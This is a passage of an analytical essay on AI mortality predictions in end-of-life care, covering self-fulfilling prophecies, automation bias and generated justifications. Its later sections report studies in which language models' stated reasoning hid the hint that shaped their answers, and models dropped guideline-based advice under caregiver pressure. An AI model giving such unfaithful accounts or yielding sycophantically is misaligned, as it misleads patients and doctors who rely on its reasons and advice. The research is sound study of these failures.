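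A model may also be well calibrated before and after doctors start using it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model useless for decision-making, since its use has not changed anyone's outcome. That seems too strong for end-of-life care. If doctors dropped a treatment that was not prolonging anyone's life, survival would stay the same and the model would remain calibrated, but the patients would avoid the treatment's side effects. Unchanged calibration is therefore about the best result to hope for from a model that advises doctors to stop treatment.

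### What a photograph can predict about one patient

Researchers at Mass General Brigham in Boston have published a model in *The Lancet Digital Health* that predicts survival from a photograph of a cancer patient's face. Haugg, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the model in an earlier preprint, *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)*. They first trained it on more than 40 million faces, then on 34,389 photographs of cancer patients, and tested it on 3,822 more. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *AI przewidziała poziom ryzyka śmierci. Jak tego dokonała?* reports that 52.5% of the 122 patients the model rated as high risk died within 90 days, compared with about 2% of the 975 in the lowest-risk group.

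The model clearly separates these two groups, but 58 of the 122 patients rated high-risk were still alive after 90 days, while 64 (52.5%) had died. A doctor who treated a high-risk rating as a prediction of death would have been wrong about nearly half of them. With only 122 patients, the true death rate in such a group could plausibly be from about 44% to 61%.

Even an exact figure of 52.5% wouldn't establish any one patient's chance of dying. All 122 patients might have had a roughly even chance, or 64 might have been almost certain to die and 58 almost certain to live, with nothing in their photographs to tell them apart. The record would be the same in both cases, and the model would be equally well calibrated. In the second case, a doctor who knew the patients' scans and blood tests might be able to tell which patients would die.

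Across the whole test group, the model's discrimination score was 0.72. This score is a version of the AUC that accounts for when patients died, and it means the model correctly ranks which of two patients will die sooner about 72% of the time. A second model estimates a patient's biological age from the face. Among Dutch patients aged 60 and over, it scored 0.66 for predicting death within three months, compared with 0.63 for the patients' actual ages.

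The Dutch results also show why a cut-off chosen in one hospital may not suit another. A rule that treated patients as frail if the age model estimated them to be at least five years older than they were would have flagged 33.0% of the Boston patients and 46.8% of the Dutch patients. The Dutch patients may really have been frailer, or the photographs may have differed.

Harvard Gazette's *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026) suggests that a doctor might treat a patient who is biologically young for her age more aggressively than a frailer one. The model's prediction could then become self-fulfilling, because the frailer patient might die sooner from receiving less treatment. Doctors' own judgments may have had this effect before the model existed. Raymond Mak, who co-led the research, told reporters that medical students learn to judge a patient's frailty when they walk into the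 room, and that this can help decide which treatment she gets. If doctors offered less treatment to people who looked ill, and some of them died sooner as a result, the model may have learned partly from those decisions.

Mak and his colleagues say the models are not meant to replace doctors or existing clinical assessments. Matthew Liao, a bioethicist at New York University quoted by TVN24, thinks such a tool could help find people who need extra care but worries that a mistake could deny care to someone who needs it. A hospital that used the photographs only to offer more help would soon discover its mistakes, because patients wrongly rated as high risk would still be alive.

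### Looking for the missing survivors

Doctors have studied self-fulfilling prophecies most closely in patients like Hans. Withdrawal of treatment because of a poor neurological prognosis is the most common cause of death in hospital care after cardiac arrest, according to *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*. Doctors base this prognosis on tests such as eye reflexes, brain-wave recordings, the brain's response to nerve stimulation, and the blood level of an enzyme that injured nerve cells release. None of these tests needs AI, but a model trained on the same hospital records would also be missing the survivors there would have been if treatment had continued.

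*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) shows how often the outcome of full treatment is unknown. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 had a poor outcome that did not depend on withdrawal of treatment. The other 1,431 died, but it is uncertain whether they could have recovered with full treatment: 867 died after doctors withdrew treatment because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 died from organ failure or another cardiac arrest, where doctors might have held back some treatment. If all 1,431 would have died anyway, 26% of patients would have had a good outcome with full treatment. If all of them would have recovered, the figure would have been 86%. The true figure is surely much closer to 26%, but the records alone can't show how close.

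Elmer and colleagues asked 38 international experts to review these deaths in groups of three or four and estimate each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if treatment had continued. In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. This is a weak test, because the threshold is low and only one expert had to meet it. All the experts reviewing a case put the chance at 1% or more in 15.9% of cases, and at least one put it at 10% or more in only 14.2%. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and had trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment. Their estimates make it likely that some patients who died could have recovered, but can't establish what would have happened if treatment had continued.

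#### Giving less weight to affected cases

Prince and colleagues suggest that developers give less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. In the example of 1,000 flagged patients, those outcomes are the 800 deaths after withdrawal. Counting each as half a case gives 540 deaths among 600 cases, or 90%. Counting each as a tenth gives 79%. Developers recover the true figure of 70% only if they ignore the 800 deaths and use the 200 patients whose treatment continued.

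Even that works only if the 200 patients whose treatment continued were typical of everyone the model flagged, and doctors don't choose at random whom to keep treating. Suppose they continued with the patients who seemed strongest, and 80 of the 200 died. The model would appear to be right about 40% of flagged patients, even if 70% of the whole group would have died even with treatment. If doctors continued mainly because families insisted, and those patients were the sickest, 180 might die and the model would appear to be 90% accurate. Developers can adjust for recorded differences, such as age, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression.

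Prince and colleagues acknowledge that discounting cases leaves a system with less data to learn from. The loss is greatest where doctors follow the model most closely. If they withdrew treatment from 990 of the 1,000 patients, the developers would have only ten cases left to use.

#### Learning where treatment continues

In some countries, law, culture or religion discourages doctors from withdrawing treatment, so patients with a poor prognosis stay on it and researchers can see what happens to them. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) cites large studies from South Korea and Italy. In both, no patient with the combinations of two bad test results that guidelines recommend as evidence of a poor prognosis had a good outcome.

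Goetze and colleagues looked for similar evidence in Germany, where withdrawal does happen. They studied 101 patients who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome, ranging from no symptoms to moderate disability. None of the 16 patients with at least two bad results by day 14 had a good outcome.

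This is reassuring, since it suggests that doctors can identify some patients who will not recover. But 16 patients are too few to establish near-certainty. If 17% of such patients recovered, a group of 16 would still contain no recoveries about one time in 20. The rule also identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly, so most families would still have been waiting for an answer.

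Excluding patients whose doctors withdrew treatment early also removed the patients for whom the question matters most. Of the 39 excluded for this reason, 48% of those tested had no brain response to nerve stimulation, compared with 7% of the patients who stayed in the study and had poor outcomes. Only three patients in the main analysis had that result by day 14, so the study provides very little evidence about a test that may have led doctors to withdraw treatment.

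Goetze and colleagues found that the excluded patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did badly despite continued treatment. A model based on the remaining patients gave 27 of 30 excluded patients at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome. This is evidence against widespread premature withdrawal, as they argue, but only if the same test results predict the same outcomes in both groups. Nobody can check that directly in patients who have died.

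Some hospitals have had a few patients who stayed on treatment despite bad results. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports that such patients left one hospital in a coma or unresponsive, and that long-term follow-up found no unexpected recovery. Elmer and colleagues add a caution about all such evidence: doctors who never withdraw treatment may still treat a patient less intensively once they think he will die.

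#### Waiting longer

Guidelines advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours after cardiac arrest before making a prognosis. In the American records, half of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours and a quarter within 37. A quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake. Some of the earliest withdrawals may therefore have come before doctors could reliably tell who would recover.

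Waiting also gives doctors a chance to repeat the tests. In the German study, one patient had two bad results in the first week (absent eye reflexes and a very abnormal brain-wave recording) but later had a good outcome. By the second week, none of that patient's results was bad. Goetze and colleagues found that using each patient's first reflex test wrongly predicted a poor outcome for 18% of those who did well, compared with 3% when using the latest test within 14 days.

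*Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, a trial protocol, requires a doctor who doesn't know which treatment the patient received to make the prognosis after 72 hours, without giving a recommendation about withdrawing life-prolonging treatment. This keeps the trial's treatments from influencing the prognosis, but the patient's own doctors can still act on the prognosis.

A delay helps only if doctors keep to it and the extra time settles the prognosis. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that, in one group of patients, doctors limited treatment early in about a third of those whose prognosis was still indeterminate. Longer treatment is also bad for a patient who would not have wanted it, and for anyone who needs his bed. A time-limited trial is a reasonable compromise, provided the doctors don't treat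 the agreed date as a deadline for stopping treatment.

#### Randomised trials

The most direct test would be to decide at random which patients with a very poor prognosis stop treatment, but few people would think that acceptable. A hospital group could instead choose at random which of its hospitals show doctors the model's predictions, then compare the outcomes of all their patients.

Suppose doctors without the model would withdraw treatment from 500 of the 1,000 patients it would have flagged. In their hospitals 850 patients would die (500 + 70% of the other 500), compared with 940 in the hospitals using the model. The trial would show 90 extra deaths that would have counted as correct predictions in an accuracy study. It should also record whether patients got the treatment they wanted, since some of the 90 might have preferred to stop treatment.

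But if doctors without the model were already withdrawing treatment from 800 patients, each set of hospitals would have 940 deaths. The trial would find no difference, even though 240 of the patients who died in each set could have survived. Such a trial can show whether a model makes current practice worse, but not whether the model's or the doctors' predictions are right.

### Trials that prompted a conversation

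Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran a randomised trial that used mortality predictions to prompt oncologists to discuss patients' goals and wishes, a much less drastic use than advising patients to forgo treatment. Manz and colleagues reported the first results in 2020. An algorithm estimated cancer patients' risk of dying within six months. Oncologists received weekly emails listing high-risk patients and comparing how often they and their colleagues had held these discussions, as well as a text message on the day of the appointment. Groups of clinicians began receiving these prompts at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare periods with and without them.

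The trial covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. Among high-risk patients, the share of appointments with a recorded conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2%. In a longer follow-up published in 2023, Manz and colleagues found that 7.5% of patients who died after the prompts began had received cancer drugs near the end of life, compared with 10.4% of those who died earlier. Hospice enrolment, deaths in hospital and intensive care near the end of life did not change significantly.

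These are good results for an algorithm that identifies patients for doctors to talk to. They don't show that the predictions alone caused the change, since doctors also received reminders and saw how they compared with colleagues. They are even weaker evidence about an algorithm that recommends stopping treatment. A 10% risk of dying soon is a good reason to ask a patient what she wants, because the conversation takes only half an hour of her oncologist's time if she goes on to live for years. The same risk would be a terrible reason to withdraw her treatment.

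The fall in the use of cancer drugs is harder to interpret. Patients who talked about their wishes may have avoided treatment they did not want, but the figures cover only patients who died, so they leave out anyone who kept taking the drugs and lived. For Alice, the trials support using a forecast to prompt Bob to ask about her hopes, which is how he would learn about her granddaughter. They provide no evidence that he should follow an algorithm's advice against chemotherapy.

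### Whether doctors predict any better

Prince and colleagues would require a model to be at least as accurate as the alternatives, and cite research that doctors' prognoses are often inaccurate, particularly in palliative care. Mass General Brigham, describing its own researchers' work, reports that FaceAge, the forerunner of its newer age model, outperformed clinicians at predicting short-term life expectancy in patients receiving palliative radiotherapy. Mirosław Bober, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, points out that the newer study did not test whether the AI detects anything a doctor would miss.

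The experts in the American study, who were specialists in cardiac arrest, often disagreed. They rated each patient's chance of recovery on a seven-step scale from none to better than even. In 45.7% of cases their answers were at least two steps apart, as when one expert saw no chance and another put it at between 1% and 5%. The study also included 30 hidden test cases of patients who had recovered, and the experts gave each of them at least a 25% chance. This shows that they can recognise patients who are likely to do well, which is easier than telling a hopeless case from one with a small chance.

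Elmer and colleagues suspect that doctors' judgment suffers from the same circularity as the models'. Doctors become experts by making predictions and seeing what happens. When a doctor expects a patient to die and stops treatment, the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction. The doctor never finds out whether the patient would have survived with treatment, and may be a little more pessimistic about the next one.

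When withdrawing treatment causes death, it is very hard to show whether the doctor or the model is better, even by counting only the cases where they disagree. Whichever one the hospital follows when it stops treatment will appear more accurate. Suppose the doctor expects 100 patients to die and the model expects them to live. If the doctor withdraws treatment, all 100 die, and the records show him right every time and the model wrong every time. If instead the model expects the patients to die, the doctor expects them to live, and the hospital follows the model, the records show the model right every time and the doctor wrong.

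A fair comparison needs patients whose treatment continued regardless of what the system or the doctor predicted. For a forecast such as Alice's, a trial can provide this by assigning similar patients to chemotherapy or palliative care and following both groups. This is much harder for a man on a ventilator, and harder still when the system recommends stopping and his doctor would continue. A hospital most needs to know how often the system is right in those cases of disagreement, as the earlier arithmetic on wrong stops showed.

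### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

A model may be more accurate for some groups than for others, and withdrawing treatment can hide the difference. For example, the 1,000 flagged patients might consist of two groups of 500. With full treatment, 80% of group A and 60% of group B would die, but doctors withdraw treatment from 400 patients in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
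| Would die with full treatment | 80% | 60% |
| Recorded deaths | 480 of 500 | 460 of 500 |
| Recorded accuracy | 96% | 92% |
| Deaths of patients who would have survived | 80 | 160 |

An auditor would see a gap of four percentage points, but the real gap is 20. Group B loses twice as many patients who could have lived.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe how a model can also harm groups unequally without making any errors. Suppose that two groups of patients have the same disease, and 40% of each would survive with good care. One group has always had good care. The other has had worse care, and 20% of its patients have survived. A model trained on their records would correctly predict 40% survival for the first group and 20% for the second. If a hospital then withheld treatment from everyone with less than a 25% chance of survival, it would deny treatment to the group it had already treated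 badly. Comparing the model's error rates across groups would not reveal this, because its predictions matched the records in both.

Prince and colleagues raise a related problem with rationing by cost-effectiveness. Poor people often need more care because of their living conditions, so a model may predict that treating them is worse value than treating someone else with a similar illness. Prince and colleagues think that replacing cruder predictions about groups with predictions based on more facts about the individual could partly reduce this bias. It could, but a fact such as a long history of untreated illness may carry the same disadvantage into the individual prediction.

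Evidence of accuracy may be scarce for smaller groups, as it is for the face-photograph model. Its 3,822 test patients were 87.6% White, 4.9% Black (about 190 people) and 3.1% Asian (about 120). Haugg and colleagues say that the models generalised across age, sex, race and type of cancer. But the survival model's discrimination varied from 0.88 in one subgroup to 0.53, barely better than chance, in another. For Hispanic patients, its score had no statistically significant association with survival, and the range of uncertainty was very wide.

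It also gave women a higher median risk score than men, 0.357 compared with 0.214. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the women may have been more seriously ill. Comparing predicted with actual deaths separately for each sex would help to settle the question. The same comparison by race requires data on patients' race, which Elmer and colleagues did not collect for their 2,391 patients because the hospital's records were too unreliable.

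## Whether stated reasons and human reviewers catch wrong advice

If a hospital can't fully trust a system's record, its patients depend on someone noticing when a particular recommendation is wrong. Everyone who would let Bob use the algorithm's advice relies on this to some extent. They expect Bob to spot a mistaken fact about Alice's cancer and Alice to spot a value judgment she doesn't share.

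Researchers test whether people catch wrong advice by giving them advice the researchers know is wrong and counting how often they follow it. The experiments below used diagnosis and similar questions, which researchers can score against right answers. None of them involved doctors deciding whether to stop a patient's treatment, where mistakes are harder to recognise.

### Doctors given faulty advice

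Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and test results, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each was assigned three predictions from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias. About half the participants also saw an explanation based on the X-ray image.

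| Prediction shown | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it, and explanations recovered only about two points of the loss. That recovery was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points), so the explanations may have lowered accuracy slightly further or reversed more than half the loss. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were on their own.

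Explanations of this kind may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant.

Language models give reasons in sentences, which a doctor can dispute. *Deciphering Diagnoses*, an early study by Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023), suggested that these reasons could also mislead doctors. Three experienced doctors agreed with diagnoses more often when a language model had explained them, although the explanations had potential errors in 5 to 30% of cases.

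*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others.

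The doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore be help that the doctors given bad advice never received, and the rest is harm from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The trial can't separate the two, but its result makes it hard to believe that a training course is enough to solve the problem.

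Experience helps more. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more training gave marked protection, though in a small sample of people reading written cases.

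Ten correct suggestions are a very short record, whereas Bob's algorithm is supported by studies. Unlike many of the radiologists, Bob noticed that the algorithm's recommendation conflicted with his own judgment, but he still deferred to it.

Telling doctors how far to trust each answer seems to work better than explaining it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 trained doctors, who again had six cases and three planted errors, this time in advice from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw ChatGPT's score on a standard benchmark. Each recommendation also came with a traffic-light colour and an accuracy rating, averaged across three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

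Planted errors are a favourable test for such a warning, because the researchers put them into ChatGPT's advice by hand and the other models were unlikely to repeat them. Models that learn from similar text may also make similar mistakes, and a green light would then appear beside a wrong answer. A warning about advice to stop treatment would have a further difficulty, because agreement among three models on palliative care for Alice might only reflect a shared judgement about how much six months of life is worth.

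### Sources that seem to support the advice

A system can also cite its sources and leave the doctor to judge whether they support its answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built such a system for skin disease, described in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. It searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, writes an answer and links it to the passages it found. In their experiment, 46 doctors from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw the system's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

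Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The 219 decisions in which either the doctor or the system, but not both, was right at first are more informative.

| | At least one source seemed to support the system | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| System right, doctor wrong | 121 | 50 |
| Doctor then took the correct advice | 93 (77%) | 17 (34%) |
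| Doctor right, system wrong | 23 | 25 |
| Doctor then kept the correct answer | 8 (35%) | 23 (92%) |

Doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when wrong advice seemed to have a source behind it, and in 2 of 25 when it didn't. Both groups are small. Chanda and colleagues also did not choose at random which answers would have good sources, so the questions in the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, the doctors may have found a source more convincing when they were already unsure.

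The doctors were right to take some notice of the sources. In these disagreements, the system was right 84% of the time when a source seemed to support it (121 of 144) and 67% of the time when none did (50 of 75). That difference is moderate, yet the doctors deferred to the system three times as often in the first group (75%) as in the second (25%).

These figures also give some support to the view that accuracy is enough. If the doctors had always adopted the system's answer, they would have been right in 171 of the 219 disagreements. Using their own judgment, they were right in 141. They gave up 17 correct answers and kept 61 wrong ones, while always deferring would have meant giving up 48 correct answers and keeping no wrong ones. If giving up a correct answer is about twice as bad as keeping a wrong one, the two policies are equally good. If it is worse than that, the doctors' judgment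 was better than constant deference. Many people would consider it much more than twice as bad when the advice is to stop life-prolonging treatment against a doctor's opinion.

Poor reasons can also turn doctors against good advice. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked the outputs of several systems after seeing how each had reasoned. In 50 cases they rejected the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model because it was circular or invented, and in 49 of those they did not rank its final output first. For another system in the study, which reasoned without acting as an agent, the rate of trust in incorrect outputs was 27.4% and the rate of distrust in correct ones was 52.9%. Muralidharan and colleagues worried that Hal would reject palliative care on hearing about the badminton, and doctors evidently react to poor reasons in a similar way.

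### Patients as reviewers

Alice, who has no medical training, has to judge an argument for palliative care. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports experiments in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI model and different kinds of explanation. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, a language model's explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. No other kind of explanation had such large effects in either direction. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors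 did.

If the two effects are on the same scale, lay people gain from such explanations only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21 ÷ 34). Most medical systems would exceed that on average. In the invented group of 150 patients about whom the doctor and the system disagreed, the system was right 67% of the time, so an argument from it would barely help them, and would do net harm if wrongly stopping treatment counted double. The figures for skin conditions won't carry over exactly to cancer treatment, but they suggest that a patient's agreement is weak evidence that the facts in an argument are correct.

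In Justifiable AI, the proposed system that would write an argument for each recommendation, Alice would judge only whether six more months are worth the discomfort, which no expert knows better than she does. But a fluent argument can mix medical forecasts with value judgments. For example, "chemotherapy would bring little worthwhile benefit" contains a forecast, which she can't check, and a value judgment, which she can easily overlook. A doctor could separate the two so that she can review the value judgment.

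The physicians in this study did better than earlier experiments suggested they would, perhaps partly because of the order of events. When they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding for themselves, they deferred to it more, and they deferred most when a language model's explanation came first. Bob already favoured chemotherapy when he read the algorithm's output, but if he had read it before examining Alice, he might never have realised that he disagreed with it.

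### Whether a model's stated reasons are its own

People who read an argument usually take it to be why the system reached its advice. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether that is true of models that write out their reasoning before they answer:

1. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
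2. They asked the same question again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option.
3. They picked out the cases in which the model switched to the option in the hint, since the hint had very probably caused the change.
4. They checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint that had influenced its answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning presented the answer as if the model had reached it from the question alone. Both models date from early 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The experiment tested only hints that the researchers chose, and a model may report other influences more reliably.

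Another method is to trace the calculations inside a model, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, did in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method people learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one. The answer was right and the described method was sound, but it did not match the calculation the researchers had traced.

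In *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, Byrnes and Robinson (2025) expect something similar from a language model that explains another system's advice. They imagine an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf. He knows he can't say so, so he looks up the reasons doctors usually give. Each may be a real reason for a caesarean in some cases, but none is why he recommended this one. They think a language model asked to defend an ethics program's verdict would do the same, because it would report why some people might favour that course.

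Defenders of Justifiable AI can accept all of this, since they never claimed that the second system describes the first. If the obstetrician's patient needed a caesarean, the reasons he looked up would be true of her. But she would usually take his recommendation as a sign that an expert had weighed those reasons in her case, and he hadn't. The harm lies in that false impression. Generated arguments can avoid it by including a warning that the algorithm's advice may have had a different basis, though people who read a persuasive argument may not keep the warning in mind.

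If a second system is asked to argue for the advice, its argument is evidence for that advice only if it could not have defended the opposite as convincingly. A hospital could test this by having the system defend a mix of real and reversed recommendations, then asking doctors to identify which arguments supported the real ones. If the doctors could not tell, reading the argument would not help them catch a wrong recommendation.

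### Advice that bends to the person asking

Language models tend to agree with the people who use them, a fault known as sycophancy. In an October 2026 experiment, reported in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues studied this fault when the user is someone other than the patient. They used 450 cases based on clinical guidelines, divided equally between older adults, children and animals. One language model played a doctor or vet, a second played the caregiver, such as the patient's adult daughter, and a third judged whether the resulting care was appropriate.

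Each case had a guideline-supported course of care and a worse alternative. In one version, the caregiver asked what to do and then discussed the answer. In another, she wanted the worse alternative and kept asking for it for up to five exchanges. The medical facts stayed the same. The table gives the share of cases in which a model that had answered the neutral question appropriately later gave inappropriate advice.

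| Model | Neutral discussion | Caregiver wants worse care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Most models kept to appropriate advice after the caregiver's first request. Claude Sonnet 5 had stopped giving appropriate advice in 7.1% of cases after one message and in 42.0% after two. Emotional pressure and claims to know the patient best made little difference unless the caregiver also asked for the worse care. Asking for the worse care and saying that the better care was impractical had the largest effect, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate to 65.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol kept to appropriate advice only 56.9% of the time in decisions about nutrition and hydration, the category that seems closest to life-prolonging treatment.

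The size of the effect is uncertain because a language model judged the conversations. Two medical trainees reviewed a sample of them. In the part of the sample that allowed a direct comparison, pressure raised the failure rate by 20.0 and 16.7 percentage points according to the trainees' ratings, and by 46.7 points according to the model's. The caregivers were also simulated and instructed to persist, and real relatives may give up sooner.

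An adviser is sometimes right to change its advice after hearing what someone wants. Alice's wish to see the birth is an excellent reason to change a recommendation for palliative care. A daughter who says that her father would hate to live on a ventilator has also given evidence about him, and a good adviser would take it into account. A daughter who says for the fourth time that she wants the ventilator off, or who says that visiting is difficult, has given no new evidence. A good adviser would not change its advice in response, at least until it had asked what her father wanted.

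When caregivers pressed for worse care, the models rarely asked about the patient's own preferences or suggested checking them. They did so in 12.6% of the replies that gave way and 17.5% of the final replies that held firm. In a subset of cases about older adults, Mishra and colleagues had the patient make the same request herself. The models hardly distinguished between her request and her adult child's. The failure rate rose by 35.4 points when the patient asked and by 33.4 points when her child did, a difference well within chance.

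This is a serious problem for a system that generates justifications on demand for surrogates. A son who wants treatment stopped, perhaps because he can't bear the visits or is worried about money, could keep asking until he got a well-written case for stopping. His sister could get an equally good case for continuing, and each would go into the meeting with the doctor believing that an impartial system supported their view. In the children's cases, an instruction to put the patient's care first cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failures from 40.1% to 32.4% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 56.7% to 42.1%. Keeping the recommendation fixed in a separate system would help more, because the family could then press only for a different argument.

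### Asking for the best case on both sides

A hospital could require the system to write the strongest case for each option, regardless of who asks or what they want. People would then have much less incentive to press it for a particular answer. The brother and sister would receive the same two arguments, so neither could claim that the system's output favored their side.

Some evidence suggests that opposing arguments help people find the truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judges could not read. The models could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But every question had a right answer, and the decisive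 evidence was in a text that both models could search.

A second argument would not help Alice if the algorithm had found signs in her blood tests that chemotherapy would fail early, but the system writing the arguments didn't have that information. Both arguments would be based on chemotherapy giving her seven months. Arguing both sides can expose a weakness that one side has a reason to point out, but it can't supply a fact that both sides lack.

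Giving both sides equal space can also mislead. If an unconscious man has a 1% chance of recovery, a capable language model can still write a moving page about that chance, and his family may conclude that the odds are roughly even. Both arguments would need to give the same tested forecast, with its uncertainty, before they differ on what to do. For a decision like Alice's, where the forecasts are settled and the choice depends on her values, two honest arguments would probably help more than one. They would show her that one option favors comfort and the other favors time, and she could decide which matters more without first having to refute a recommendation.

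### The authority dilemma

A hospital has to decide what happens when its staff disagree with the system. Byrnes and Robinson think there is no satisfactory answer for programs that give ethical advice. If staff are free to disregard the program, they will follow it only when they already agree with it, so consulting it is pointless. If they must follow it, nobody can stop a mistaken recommendation.

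Their example comes from a real consultation. A 17-year-old who had been HIV-positive since birth was worn out by treatment and began refusing his antiretroviral drugs. His refusal distressed the nurses, and so did the idea of forcing the drugs on him. A clinical ethicist agreed that it can be right to override a distressed patient when a single dose would save his life. But staff would have had to force the drugs on this patient twice a day, indefinitely, and the drugs could not do him lasting good without his cooperation. The nurses then understood why his case was different and could explain it to his family.

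If a program had told the nurses to respect the patient's refusal without giving reasons, those who leaned that way would have gone along with it, and the others would have been as unsure as before. If the hospital had made the program's advice binding, and it had recommended force because somebody mistyped an entry, the nurses would have had to hold him down. Byrnes and Robinson add that hospitals can't avoid this problem by employing ethicists to check each recommendation, since the ethicists would have to review every case themselves and the program would save nothing.

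One reply is that people find human ethicists useful even though hospitals don't require staff to follow their advice. Byrnes and Robinson answer that an ethicist gives reasons, which a doctor has to address before rejecting the advice, and can respond to the doctor's objections. An ethicist can also ask about things that forms don't cover. Language models can now do versions of these things, but it is less clear whether they do them well enough, since some readily drop a sound position when a user objects.

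Optional advice can add something even when the program gives no reasons, because a disagreement can prompt a second look. In the invented group of 1,000 patients, the doctor and the system disagreed about 150. If the hospital sends only those 150 to an independent second doctor, who gets 80% of them right, it makes 120 correct decisions among them, compared with 100 if it always deferred to the system and 50 if it always followed the first doctor. It also avoids reviewing the other 850, so the program saves most of the work that Byrnes and Robinson say it can't save.

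This arrangement is better than deferring to the system only if the second doctor is right more than two-thirds of the time. The second doctor may not be that accurate, since the first doctor got most of these cases wrong. The arrangement also doesn't help when the first doctor and the system make the same mistake. They agreed on 850 patients and were both wrong on 100 of them, and nobody would look at those patients again. When the advice is to forgo treatment, these shared errors could be the most dangerous, because everyone involved would feel sure.

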